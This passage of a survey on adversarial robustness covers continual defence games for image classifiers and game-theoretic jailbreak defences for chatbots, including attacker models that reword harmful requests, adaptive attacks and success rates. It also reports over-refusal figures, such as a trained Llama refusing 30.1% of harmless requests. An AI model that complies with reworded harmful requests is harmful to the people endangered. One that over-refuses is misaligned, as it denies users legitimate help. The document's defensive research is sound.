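
If the specialists' errors are 40% and 42%, and the defence's accuracy is 55% on the first attack and 35% on the second, the ratio is 10. A lower ratio is better.

The published values are far higher, for example 5,823 for PAT and 4,947 for PAT with the variation penalty. Accuracies can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so a value of 5,823 requires two attacks whose difficulties differ by less than 0.02 points, or fewer than two of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. The constant therefore depends heavily on near ties between specialists, and retraining the specialists could change it a lot.

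The MultiRobustBench website advises comparing stability constants only between defences that used the same attacks in training. In such comparisons, the variation penalty reduced the constant relative to ordinary adversarial training, from 2,310 to 1,801 for $\ell_\infty$ noise and from 1,110 to 905 for $\ell_2$ noise.

### Larger networks, longer training and more data

Earlier work found that larger networks and more data can improve robustness to a single known attack. Dai and colleagues tested whether this also holds for unknown attacks by training their own networks on LPIPS attacks, $\ell_\infty$ noise, $\ell_2$ noise, or a random choice among three kinds of noise.

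| Change | Average ratio | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Larger ResNet | Usually lower | Usually lower |
| Longer training | Higher | Lower |
| A million synthetic images | Higher | Little change with LPIPS or $\ell_\infty$ training, lower with $\ell_2$, higher with three kinds of noise |

The smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally did better than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attack types used in training. However, larger networks trained on LPIPS attacks tended to have better worst-case ratios for spatial shifts and colour changes.

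Additional data still helped on average. It failed to help only in the worst case, and only with some kinds of training. Longer training also raised the average ratio, although with a single known attack it can lead to robust overfitting. With additional data, the average ratio of a network trained on LPIPS attacks rose to 69.14. Dai and colleagues call this the best result so far, but they used weaker noise attacks here than on the leaderboard, and they say the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

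The decline with longer training is partly because an untrained network is essentially guessing, so it starts out right about 10% of the time under any attack. As training on $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ noise begins, the network becomes vulnerable to attacks it hasn't seen, and its worst-case ratio drops towards zero within the first 50 passes through the data.

With LPIPS training, the decline came mainly from elastic distortion. Dai and colleagues then added elastic distortion to the training attacks, so it was no longer unknown to the network, but the training curves hardly changed.

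## How does the game change when attacks are discovered over time?

The defences in *MultiRobustBench* stay the same after deployment. In practice, a defender who learns of a new attack can update the model, but none of the games so far allows this. If the robust error exceeds its threshold, the defender loses and can only start a new game. In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues add time to the game, so that either side can learn of new attacks and the defender can respond. They call this version continual adaptive robustness.

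### Two growing knowledge sets

Let $K_A(t)$ be the set of attack spaces the attacker can use at time $t$, and $K_D(t)$ the set the defender knows. Neither side forgets an attack, so the sets can only grow. The game again has five steps.

1. The defender chooses a defence algorithm, which will produce a model $M(t)$ for each time $t$.
2. The attacker chooses attack procedures for each time. They may search only the attack spaces in $K_A(t)$, but the attacker may study the defence algorithm first.
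3. The algorithm produces $M(t)$ from the training data, the attacks in $K_D(t)$ and the earlier models.
4. At each time, $M(t)$ has to classify attacked test inputs.
5. The defender wins if, with high probability, the clean error never exceeds $\delta_c$ and the robust error always meets the threshold for the current situation.

The game has two thresholds for robust error, a strict one, $\delta_k$, and a looser one, $\delta_u$. It also has a grace period, $\Delta t$, for the defender to update the model.

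| Situation at time $t$ | Attacks that count | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has an attack that $K_D(t)$ doesn't cover | $K_A(t)$ | $\delta_u$ |
| The defender learned of a new attack less than $\Delta t$ ago | $K_D(t)$ | $\delta_u$ |
| Neither | $K_D(t)$ | $\delta_k$ |

(In the first row, the published condition refers to a time $t'$ that it doesn't define. The current time is the natural reading.)

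The defender can use any of the usual measures of robust error over a set of attacks, such as average or union error. Dai and colleagues define these measures with ideal attacks, so under a literal reading of their definitions, the attacker's choice of procedures in step 2 does not affect who wins.

### A timeline

Suppose $\delta_k=0.45$, $\delta_u=0.75$ and the grace period is ten days. At first both sides know only $\ell_2$ noise. On day 30, a research group publishes an attack that uses small spatial shifts, and both sides learn of it at once. On day 100, the attacker privately discovers colour changes. The defender's security team finds the same attack on day 160. The last column gives hypothetical union errors for the deployed model.

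| Days | Attacker can use | Defender knows | Threshold | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Noise | Noise | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 30–40 | Noise, shifts | Noise, shifts | 0.75 | 0.70, then 0.42 from day 38 |
| 40–100 | Noise, shifts | Noise, shifts | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 100–160 | Noise, shifts, colour | Noise, shifts | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 160–170 | All three | All three | 0.75 | 0.60, then 0.44 from day 168 |
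| From 170 | All three | All three | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The defender wins here, assuming the clean error also stays low enough. On day 100, the error rises from 0.42 to 0.60, although the model hasn't changed, because the attacker can now use another attack.

Meeting $\delta_u$ depends on how well the defender prepared for attacks it had not yet seen. If the first model had an error of 0.80 on noise and shifts together, the defender would lose on day 30, before any update could be ready. Meeting $\delta_k$ depends instead on how well the defender can update the model within ten days.

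The game doesn't penalise slow detection, because the grace period starts only when the defender learns of an attack. If the security team had taken two years to find the colour attack, the defender would still have won.

However, it can penalise a defender for looking for weaknesses. Suppose the security team finds one that no attacker knows about, and no update can bring the error below 0.45 when that weakness is exploited. The defender loses after ten days, but would still be winning if the team had never looked.

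### The earlier games as special cases

If the knowledge sets never change, the second row of the table of conditions never applies, and the game reduces to one of the earlier problems.

- **One attack, known to both sides.** Only the third row applies, so $\delta_k$ plays the part of $\delta_r$. This is the single-attack game, apart from the use of ideal attacks.
- **Several attacks, known to both sides.** The third row applies again, now with an error measure for several attacks.
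- **An attack that the defender doesn't know.** The first row applies throughout, and the defender only ever has to meet $\delta_u$.

The timeline includes all three cases. The game starts with a single attack, has two known attacks after day 40, and has an unforeseen attack from day 100 to day 160.

### When the strict threshold never applies

Suppose the attacker always has at least one attack that the defender doesn't know. This is probably realistic for image classifiers, because images can be changed in so many ways. The first row then always applies, and the strict threshold never does. A defender could let the error under ordinary $\ell_2$ noise, which it has known from the start, rise from 0.30 to 0.75 and still win, as long as the union error over all the attacker's options was no higher.

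The looser threshold may also have to be very high. In the earlier test with twelve attack types, the network trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise had a union error of 91.6%. If the attacker had all twelve, the defender would win with this network only if $\delta_u$ were at least 0.916. That threshold would allow nearly the same error under the one attack used in training.

The strict threshold also never applies if the defender discovers each new attack before the previous grace period ends. With a discovery every seven days and a grace period of ten, the defender is always in a grace period. Even a minor discovery restarts it. If the defender knows $\ell_2$ noise up to 0.50 and learns of $\ell_2$ noise up to 0.51, the looser threshold applies to every attack for another ten days.

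Dai and colleagues restated the definition in 2025 with a single knowledge set of the attacks that the defender has discovered so far. If the defender discovered any of these attacks less than $\Delta t$ ago, the union loss over the set must stay within the looser threshold. Otherwise, it must stay within the strict one. The restated definition has no separate condition on clean error.

This removes the first problem, because an attack that only the attacker knows no longer suspends the strict threshold. Between days 100 and 160, the defender would have to keep its error on noise and shifts below 0.45. But colour changes would not count during those 60 days, even if the attacker used them on every input. The problem with frequent discoveries remains.

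A different definition would avoid both problems. At every moment, it could apply the strict threshold to the attacks that the defender has known for at least $\Delta t$, and the looser one to everything the attacker can use:

$$L\big(M(t),K_D(t-\Delta t)\big)\le\delta_k,\qquad L\big(M(t),K_A(t)\big)\le\delta_u.$$

Here $L$ is the chosen measure of robust error. A new discovery would then never excuse a high error under an old attack.

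### Learning only from attacked inputs

Continual adaptive robustness is a simplified version of a harder problem that Dai and colleagues call adversarial resilience. There, nobody gives the defender a description of a new attack. Apart from the training data and an initial set of attacks, the defender has only the altered inputs that the attacker has already sent. Whenever the attacker's set grows, at some time $t'$, the defender has to satisfy

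$$\begin{aligned}
L\big(M(t'),K_A(t)\big)&\le\delta_k \quad\text{for } t<t',\\
L\big(M(t'),K_A(t')\big)&\le\delta_u,\\
L\big(M(t'+\Delta t),K_A(t')\big)&\le\delta_k.
\end{aligned}$$

The clean error must also stay below $\delta_c$ at all times.

In the timeline, the attacker discovers colour changes on day 100. That day, the error must be at most 0.45 on noise and shifts, and at most 0.75 on all three attacks. By day 110, the error on all three must be at most 0.45, whereas in the other game the defender had until day 170 to reach that level. The strict threshold of 0.45 keeps applying to older attacks however many new ones the attacker finds.

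The definition is too strict in two cases. If the attacker discovers one attack on day 100 and another on day 105, the first condition requires an error of at most 0.45 on the earlier attack after five days, although the third condition allows ten. And if the attacker discovers an attack on day 100 but first uses it on day 150, the defender has to recover by day 110 without having seen an example of it. It would make more sense to count the ten days from when the attacker first uses the attack.

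Even when examples are available, they are hard to learn from. Suppose the attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the model classifies it as a dog. Adversarial training needs the correct label, and some versions also need the original photograph, but the defender has neither. If the defender uses the model's own prediction as the label, it trains the model to repeat the mistake. Dai and colleagues suggest that a detector could pick out new attacks for people to label, or that a generative model could reconstruct the original image. The detector or generative model would then have to withstand attacks too.

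Training on incoming inputs also makes the defender vulnerable to poisoning. An attacker who knows about this training can send inputs designed to damage the next model, for instance by raising its clean error above $\delta_c$. A resilient defender therefore faces attacks on training data, which Huang and colleagues allowed but the single-attack game left out.

A third difficulty is forgetting. If nobody attacks for several months and the defender keeps updating the model on ordinary inputs, the model may lose the robustness it had at deployment. It may also lose robustness to one attack while adapting to another.

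If the defender has a description of the attack, it can run the attack on its own labelled training images, which avoids missing labels and poisoning. Forgetting can still happen, but the defender can always train on the old attacks again.

If the defender learns the correct label after every attack, and some classifier in the class withstands all the attacks, then Montasser and colleagues' earlier limit on the number of successful attacks holds even when the defender has no description of the attacks.

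### Updating the model by fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues describe two simple strategies for continual adaptive robustness. The defender can retrain from scratch on all known attacks after each discovery, but this needs a long grace period. Or it can train one model to withstand unforeseen attacks and never update it, but then $\delta_k$ has to be high.

Retraining also takes more compute as attacks accumulate. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) points out that the compute needed to train on every attack grows linearly with the number of attacks. If each attack adds one unit of compute, retraining after each of ten discoveries takes $1+2+\dots+10=55$ units in total.

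Dai and colleagues (2025) propose continual robust training as a compromise. The defender trains a network adversarially on the first attack, then briefly fine-tunes it after learning of each new one. To limit forgetting, they add a penalty based on how far an attack can move the network's scores.

For an attack space $T$ and a training example $x_i$, let

$$d_i(T)=\max_{x'\in T(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2,$$

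where $h(x)$ is the list of scores. Assume that moving the scores by a distance $c$ changes the loss by at most $M_1c$, and that the loss lies between 0 and $M_2$. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the expected losses under two attacks, with $L_1\ge L_2$. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, for $n$ independently drawn examples and with probability at least $1-p$,

$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(d_i(T_1)+d_i(T_2)\big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2n}}.$$

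For each example, the proof compares the worst altered inputs under the two attacks. In score space, the first is within $d_i(T_1)$ of the original and the second is within $d_i(T_2)$, so they are at most $d_i(T_1) + d_i(T_2)$ apart. Multiplying this sum by $M_1$ bounds the difference in loss. Hoeffding's inequality then extends the result from the $n$ examples to the whole distribution, which adds the last term.

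That last term seems too small by a factor of two. The difference between two losses can be anything from $-M_2$ to $M_2$, a range of width $2M_2$, but the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the width were $M_2$. With 10,000 examples, $M_2=1$ and $p=0.05$, the term should be about 0.027 instead of 0.014, so the correction hardly matters in practice.

Neither cross-entropy nor the 0–1 loss meets both of the theorem's conditions on the loss in general, but cross-entropy with a cap does. The network must also be independent of the $n$ examples, so the theorem doesn't directly cover distances measured on the network's training images.

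The bound helps explain how a penalty could reduce forgetting. After the defender fine-tunes on a new attack, the loss under that attack should be low. If neither attack can move the scores far, the loss under the old attack can't be much higher. But as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem compares two attacks on one network, not the networks before and after an update.

The new theorem drops their 2022 theorem's assumption that the unknown attack space contains the known one. But the bound includes $d_i(T_2)$, which the defender can't measure or directly reduce before discovering the second attack, so a guarantee for undiscovered attacks still needs some link between the two distances.

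The penalty adds $\lambda$ times the average of $d_i(T)$ to the training loss, where $T$ is the attack in use. It resembles the earlier variation penalty. By the triangle inequality, the variation is between one and two times the new distance.

### Four attacks in sequence

Dai and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. They trained the network first against $\ell_2$ noise, then against spatial shifts, $\ell_\infty$ noise and colour changes. Initial training took 100 passes through the data, and each update took ten.

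Fine-tuning on only the newest attack caused severe forgetting. When the network learned spatial shifts, its accuracy under $\ell_2$ noise fell from 69.7% to 45.5% without the penalty and from 69.8% to 62.2% with it. After the last update, union accuracy was 2.5% without the penalty and 19.2% with it.

Training on the old attacks again during fine-tuning worked much better. The defender can train on the worst known attack for each image or use Croce and Hein's error-weighted sampling. With error-weighted sampling, the penalty raised final union accuracy from 29.4% to 34.9%.

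The published accuracies also show which thresholds each method would have met. In the next table, $\delta_k$ is the highest union error over the known attacks once the model was up to date. $\delta_u$ is the highest union error just after a discovery, before the update.

| How the defender updates | Smallest $\delta_k$ | Smallest $\delta_u$ | Longest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains on the worst attack for each image | 65% | 98–99% | 79 hours |
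| Retrains on one random attack per batch | 69% | 98–99% | 12–13 hours |
| Fine-tunes on the worst attack for each image | 65% | 98–99% | 8.5 hours |
| Fine-tunes with error-weighted sampling | 71% | 98–99% | 2.4 hours |
| The same, with the penalty throughout | 65% | 85% | 3.5 hours |

The first four methods start from the same network, which was right on only 2.1% of images under spatial shifts. With the penalty, the initial network was right on 48.2%. The penalty therefore helped most before the first update, and it also let the fast sampling method match the strict threshold of slower methods. But a $\delta_u$ of 85% is a weak guarantee, since a classifier that ignores the image has an error of 90%.

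The 85% comes from the discovery of $\ell_\infty$ noise, and the previous update was partly responsible. The initial network with the penalty had 34.0% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise. After the update for spatial shifts, this fell to 15.4%, and union accuracy over all four attacks fell from 31.3% to 15.3%. An update against one attack can make the model more vulnerable to attacks that the defender hasn't discovered yet. Under the 2025 definition, this damage doesn't count until the defender discovers the attack, even if the attacker is already using it.

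### Other sequences and data sets

The order in which attacks are discovered makes a large difference. In a second CIFAR-10 sequence, the network learned $\ell_\infty$ noise first, then spatial shifts, colour changes and $\ell_2$ noise. With the penalty, a $\delta_u$ of about 70% would have been enough. The next table gives union accuracy over all four attacks for both sequences, first without the penalty and then with it. The middle columns show results for networks updated with error-weighted sampling, and the last column shows a network trained from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image.

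| Data | First attack | After initial training | After the last update | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 1.2% → 31.3% | 29.4% → 34.9% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 11.9% → 29.9% | 37.2% → 38.2% | 37.4% |
| ImageNette | $\ell_2$ | 3.2% → 18.0% | 36.3% → 42.6% | 55.3% |
| ImageNette | $\ell_\infty$ | 50.3% → 52.9% | 50.6% → 52.0% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 2.3% → 4.4% | 10.6% → 8.1% | 18.7% |
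| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 7.5% → 8.6% | 15.8% → 16.0% | 19.2% |

The penalty raised union accuracy after initial training in every case, but most of the benefit had usually disappeared by the last update. In the first CIFAR-100 sequence, the penalty lowered the final accuracy. Retraining gave the best result in every row except the second, where the network with the penalty was ahead by less than a point.

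On ImageNette, the network trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise had a union accuracy of about 50% before training on any of the other three attacks, and three updates barely changed this. A defender who knows several attacks at the start could gain a lot by choosing the right one to train on first. Dai and colleagues leave open how to make that choice.

Another penalty, which takes less compute, measures how far random noise moves the scores. In initial training on $\ell_2$ noise, it raised union accuracy over twelve attack types from 0.1% to 6.2%. During fine-tuning, however, it lowered union accuracy for many pairs of old and new attacks, while the penalty based on real attacks usually helped. For example, the penalty based on real attacks added 7.9 points when an ImageNette network trained on $\ell_2$ noise was fine-tuned on simulated snow.

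### How much time fine-tuning saves

For the first CIFAR-10 sequence, Dai and colleagues report a total of 26.9 hours for initial training and all three updates with the penalty. Training once from scratch on all four attacks took 61.1 hours with the worst attack for each image, 51.6 hours with the average over attacks, and 13.2 hours with one random attack per batch. Fine-tuning was therefore not the cheapest method in total. (An appendix gives 11.2 hours instead of 17.2 for the same initial training, which would reduce the total of 26.9 to about 21.)

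The time per update is a more useful comparison for the game than these totals, because a defender who retrains has to do so after every discovery. Once the network is deployed, the length of each update determines how long a grace period the defender needs. The last update with the penalty took 3.4 hours, about a quarter of the time the fastest retraining took.

According to estimates in the appendix, a sequence of four attacks takes roughly 17 hours with fine-tuning and 44 hours with retraining at each step. The 44-hour figure seems to be for training on random attacks. The appendix's times for retraining on the worst attack for each image add up to about 167 hours.

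The network fine-tuned with the penalty also had higher average accuracy than any of the retrained networks, 58.9% against at most 54.5%, but its union accuracy was lower than that of the network retrained on the worst attack.

### A few labelled examples of each attack

Other researchers give the defender more than unlabelled inputs but less than a full description. In *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023), the defender knows the first attack completely. Later attacks arrive in stages, and at each stage the defender receives a few altered images with their correct labels, perhaps from a security team or from users. It has to adapt before many attacks have succeeded, without storing all the old examples.

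The system keeps the original network and adds a second one for attacked images. The second network gets a new set of outputs for each attack. With ten labels, if "cat" is output 3 for the first attack, it is output 13 for the second and 23 for the third. The system needs only the last digit to recover the label, so mistaking one attack for another doesn't change the result.

At each stage, the defender trains only the new outputs and leaves the rest of the network fixed. To preserve the old decision boundaries, it stores one typical list of internal features for each label under each attack. After five new attacks, it has stored at most 60 lists, regardless of how many images it has received. A small third model weights the two networks, which helps preserve clean accuracy.

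The system also reserves space for future attacks by training with placeholder outputs from the start. It uses one placeholder per label for each future stage, so the defender has to guess how many attacks will come.

Wang and colleagues report that performance levels off as the number of attacks grows, and suggest that the system could eventually provide lasting protection. This is easier to achieve because their attacker knows the original network's architecture and training data but not the defence, and computes its attacks against the original network alone. In the single-attack game, the attacker can study the defence first, and an attack computed against the whole system might succeed much more often.

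*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) instead uses routers to combine specialised experts as attacks evolve. It also describes an earlier method that stores past samples in a buffer and uses knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. Routers may introduce a new weakness, as the router in Robust CurveMoE did.

In the game of continual adaptive robustness, an attack is new only if it has a new attack space. Dai and colleagues point out that the attacks in *Continual Adversarial Defense* share one threat model and differ in how they search for the altered image, as several $\ell_\infty$ procedures do. That sequence therefore contains only one attack space, which the defender knows from the first stage, so the knowledge sets never grow.

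## Does the formulation fit language models?

Most of the defences so far classify images. A chatbot built on a language model has a similar task, because it should refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, however an attacker words them. The parts of the single-attack game translate as follows:

| Part of the game | Image classifier | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Photograph | Request in plain words |
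| Correct output | The true label | A refusal if the request is harmful, help if it is harmless |
| Attack space | Images within a set distance | Rewordings that ask for the same thing |
| Loss | 1 for a wrong label | 1 for a harmful answer or a wrong refusal |
| Robust error | Share of attacked images misclassified | Share of reworded harmful requests that get a harmful answer |
| Clean error | Share of unaltered images misclassified | Share of harmless requests refused |

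The last two rows cover different requests, so robust error can now be lower than clean error, even under an ideal attack. A chatbot that refuses everything has a robust error of 0 and a clean error of 1, so the limit $\delta_c$ matters however strict $\delta_r$ is. (Harmful answers to unaltered requests are errors too, but tests usually report them separately.)

### What doesn't carry over

Researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) gives the example of requests for a program that deletes government files and one that reads public government files. The requests differ by only a few words, but only the first is harmful. Two prompts can also ask for the same thing without sharing any words. Researchers therefore define the attack space by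 meaning, and use another language model to judge whether a reworded request still means the same thing.

This attack space is too large to search exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token prompts, and the judge would have to check each one. Since a perfect attack oracle is infeasible, the attack procedure is often a language model trained to reword requests.

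A judge usually also decides whether the chatbot's reply was harmful. In the image game the measured error could only be too low, but a judge's mistakes can make it too low or too high. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts per request, and the judge wrongly calls 2% of safe replies harmful. If these mistakes are independent, a chatbot that never gives a harmful answer still has a measured error of $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%.

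The correct reply may also depend on something the prompt doesn't show. A student and a poisoner can send the same question about a toxic substance. Their attack spaces then overlap, as the two intervals did on the line with $r=0.6$, and no chatbot that sees only the prompt can reply correctly to both.

Finally, a conversation has several turns, and the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. A move in the game is therefore a plan for the whole conversation. Chatbots also usually draw their replies at random, so attackers can repeat a prompt until it works, just as they can with a randomised classifier.

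### A guard against a generator

Some of these problems are easier to handle if the defender is a guard, a small classifier that labels texts as harmful or harmless. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, train a guard against a generator, a language model that rewrites labelled texts so that the guard mislabels them. If $p_\theta(y\mid x')$ is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label of the altered text $x'$, their game is

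$$\min_{p_\theta}\max_{p_\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the guard's cross-entropy loss. The second is a penalty on how far the generator's distribution $p_\phi$ moves from that of a reference generator, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This penalty replaces a distance as the limit on the attacker.

They prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, and that repeated best replies converge to it if $\beta$ is large enough. The existence proof assumes finitely many texts, which is true if texts have a maximum length. It also relies on the payoff being convex in the guard's probabilities and concave in the generator's. But training adjusts neural network weights, and the payoff is generally neither convex nor concave in those. A network of fixed size also can't produce every distribution that the theorem allows.

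Convergence needs much more. Best replies went round in a cycle in the example of Balcan and colleagues, whereas here the penalty can stop the generator from overreacting. Its best reply is

$$p_\phi(x'\mid x,y)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x'\mid x,y)\;p_\theta(y\mid x')^{-1/\beta},$$

so a larger $\beta$ makes it respond less to the guard's mistakes. The proof requires

$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{1+1/\beta}}<1.$$

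Here $\gamma$ is the lowest probability the guard may give either label, $\alpha$ is the lowest overall probability with which the generator produces any text, and $\delta$ is a lower bound on the constant that makes the generator's probabilities add up to 1.

This condition is much stricter than "large enough" suggests. With $N$ possible texts, $\alpha$ is at most $1/N$. With two labels, $\gamma$ is at most ½, and $\delta$ can't be large enough to compensate. The condition therefore requires $\beta>8N$. For a million texts, $\beta$ must exceed 8 million. A text whose correct label gets a probability of only 0.1% from the guard then becomes less than 0.0001% more likely than one the guard labels correctly with certainty. So the proof guarantees convergence only for a generator that barely favors texts that fool the guard. Play may well converge at smaller values of $\beta$, but the theorem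 doesn't cover them.

The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem. Deng and colleagues add only misclassified texts to the training data, retrain the guard from scratch each round, and train the generator on pairs of texts, one that fooled the guard and one that didn't. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its test results rather than from the equilibrium.

Deng and colleagues' guard, with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 74.9 on six English tests, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, which has 8 billion. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. LlamaGuard3 did better on two of the six tests. Two of the six come from collections whose training portions Deng and colleagues used, although they removed texts that overlapped with the tests. All six are fixed collections, so the scores don't measure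 how well the guard would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues train the chatbot itself, using one model as both attacker and defender. The model first rewords a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the reworded request as the defender. It reasons in private before each move, and a separate guard judges the exchange. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so refusing everything is not a good defence.

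The payoff has one reward for harmlessness and another for refusing at the right time. If both have size 1, the defender's payoffs are:

| Prompt | Reply | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker's payoff is the negative of these numbers. Both roles also earn a reward for using the required format, and the attacker earns another if the reworded request is still harmful or harmless, whichever the original was, so the full training game is not exactly zero-sum. This last reward only loosely limits the attacker, who can turn one harmful request into a different one without penalty.

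Their safety theorem concerns a simpler zero-sum game, in which a judge rates each exchange from −1 to 1 and a plain refusal scores 0. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium payoff is at least 0. If its reply to some prompt scored below 0, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so play would not be at an equilibrium.

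The argument is sound, but it assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which is the hard part. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge. If the defender draws its replies at random, the attacker's ability to switch prompts limits only the average score for each prompt, so the defender could still occasionally give a harmful answer to a prompt that the attacker never uses at the equilibrium.

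Liu and colleagues tested the method on five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for the largest model. Training for both trained versions also included ordinary conversations, to preserve their general abilities.

| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, HarmBench | Reworded harmless requests refused |
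|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 0.8% |
| Defender trained on fixed attacks | 50.5% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Attacker and defender trained together | 37.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% |

The learning attacker helped, but it also led to slightly more wrong refusals, and it made almost no difference on a third collection of attacks. The abstract claims improvements of up to 95%. The success rate against Llama did fall by that much on one test, from 6.3% to 0.3%, but that test used unaltered harmful requests.

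Training both sides together also made the attacker's tactics more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender came to use one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender could adapt, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This fits the earlier result that an attacker gains from randomising only if the defender can respond.

The training game has only one message and one reply, and the training helped less in longer conversations. The success rate of an automated attack with several turns fell from 88% to 80% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 76% to 66% for the largest. The success rate of a single-message attack fell from 30.5% to 18.5% and from 21.8% to 10.8% for the same two models.

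### Opposed aims that don't sum to zero

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both the shared model and the zero-sum payoff. They argue that a model that can write good attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender, so they train two separate models. They also think a zero-sum payoff makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker gains whenever the defender fails to give a good reply, including when it produces gibberish.

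Their remedy is to swap the rewards. For a harmful request, they reward the attacker if the defender complies, and the defender if it deflects, which means giving safe, related information instead. For a harmless request, they reward the attacker for a deflection and the defender for compliance. Suppose each reward is 1 when earned and 0 otherwise. The payoffs for a harmful request are then:

| Reply | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, swapped rewards |
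|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum game, the attacker has no reason to prefer compliance to gibberish. With swapped rewards, the attacker is rewarded only for compliance. Robey and colleagues changed the image attacker's objective for a similar reason.

Paulus and colleagues say their game has a unique Nash equilibrium if each side can choose its probabilities freely for every prompt. They argue that the defender has one best reply to each prompt, whatever the attacker does. But a harmful and a harmless request can both lead to the same ambiguous prompt, and the best reply then depends on which of the two the attacker turns into that prompt more often. Their formula for the defender's optimal reply includes the original request, which a deployed chatbot doesn't see. An equilibrium may still exist, but this argument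 doesn't establish it.

In training, a judge first checks whether the attacker's prompt is faithful to the original request, and an unfaithful prompt can never beat a faithful one. The judge then compares two replies and picks the better one rather than scoring each. Paulus and colleagues expect such comparisons to be more reliable, because there are no true scores to check the judge's scores against.

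They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and compared the trained models with the originals and with Liu and colleagues' method. The middle columns show attack success on HarmBench requests. Two of the three adaptive attacks produce readable text.

| Model and training | Fixed prompts | Adaptive, readable | Adaptive, unreadable | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 45.0%, 48.8% | 61.6% | 0% |
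| Qwen, one model in both roles | 16.8% | 37.2%, 40.3% | 23.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen, separate models | 4.7% | 7.2%, 10.0% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 42.5%, 49.0% | 42.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama, one model in both roles | 14.9% | 23.7%, 34.5% | 25.3% | 27.2% |
| Llama, separate models | 7.4% | 9.1%, 12.8% | 24.4% | 30.1% |

Defences that looked strong on fixed prompts generally let more attacks through once the attacker could adapt to them.

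Separate models did much better against readable attacks, which were the only kind they trained on. For the Qwen model in the third row, the union error over the three adaptive attacks is between 25.3% and 42.5%.

With $\delta_r=0.15$ for each readable attack and $\delta_c=0.1$, the Qwen model wins, but the Llama model loses because of its clean error, since it refuses 30.1% of these harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama on this test. On another test of harmless requests, Llama's compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. Paulus and colleagues' comparison may also make the rival method look worse than it is, since Liu and colleagues report that their own Llama model refused only 6.4% of harmless requests from the same collection.

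Which part of the method produced the improvement? Paulus and colleagues changed one part at a time in the Qwen experiment:

| Version | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No averaging of recent weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |

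The last row refers to a technique that steadies training by having both players generate their texts with a running average of their recent weights. The attacker's learning matters less than this averaging or the form of the judgement. On HarmBench, a defender trained against an attacker that never improved was almost as robust as one trained against an attacker that learned. Much of the success therefore comes from how the defender learns rather than from the contest between two improving players.

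### Updating after each new attack

A chatbot's provider can also update the defence after deployment, as in continual adaptive robustness. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed relying on such updates after people had publicly broken strong fixed defences within hours of release.

The growing knowledge set fits language models only if each attack strategy is treated as a separate attack space, made up of the prompts that the strategy can produce. If one attack space contained every rewording with the same meaning, the attacker would have all of them from the start, and nothing would be left to discover. The defender in *Rapid Response* receives one or more prompts that worked, but no description of the strategy. This setting falls between continual adaptive robustness and the harder problem of adversarial resilience.

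The best of their five methods has three steps:

1. The defender observes a successful attack.
2. A language model writes variations on it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each strategy.
3. The defender fine-tunes a guard on these variations together with harmless prompts.

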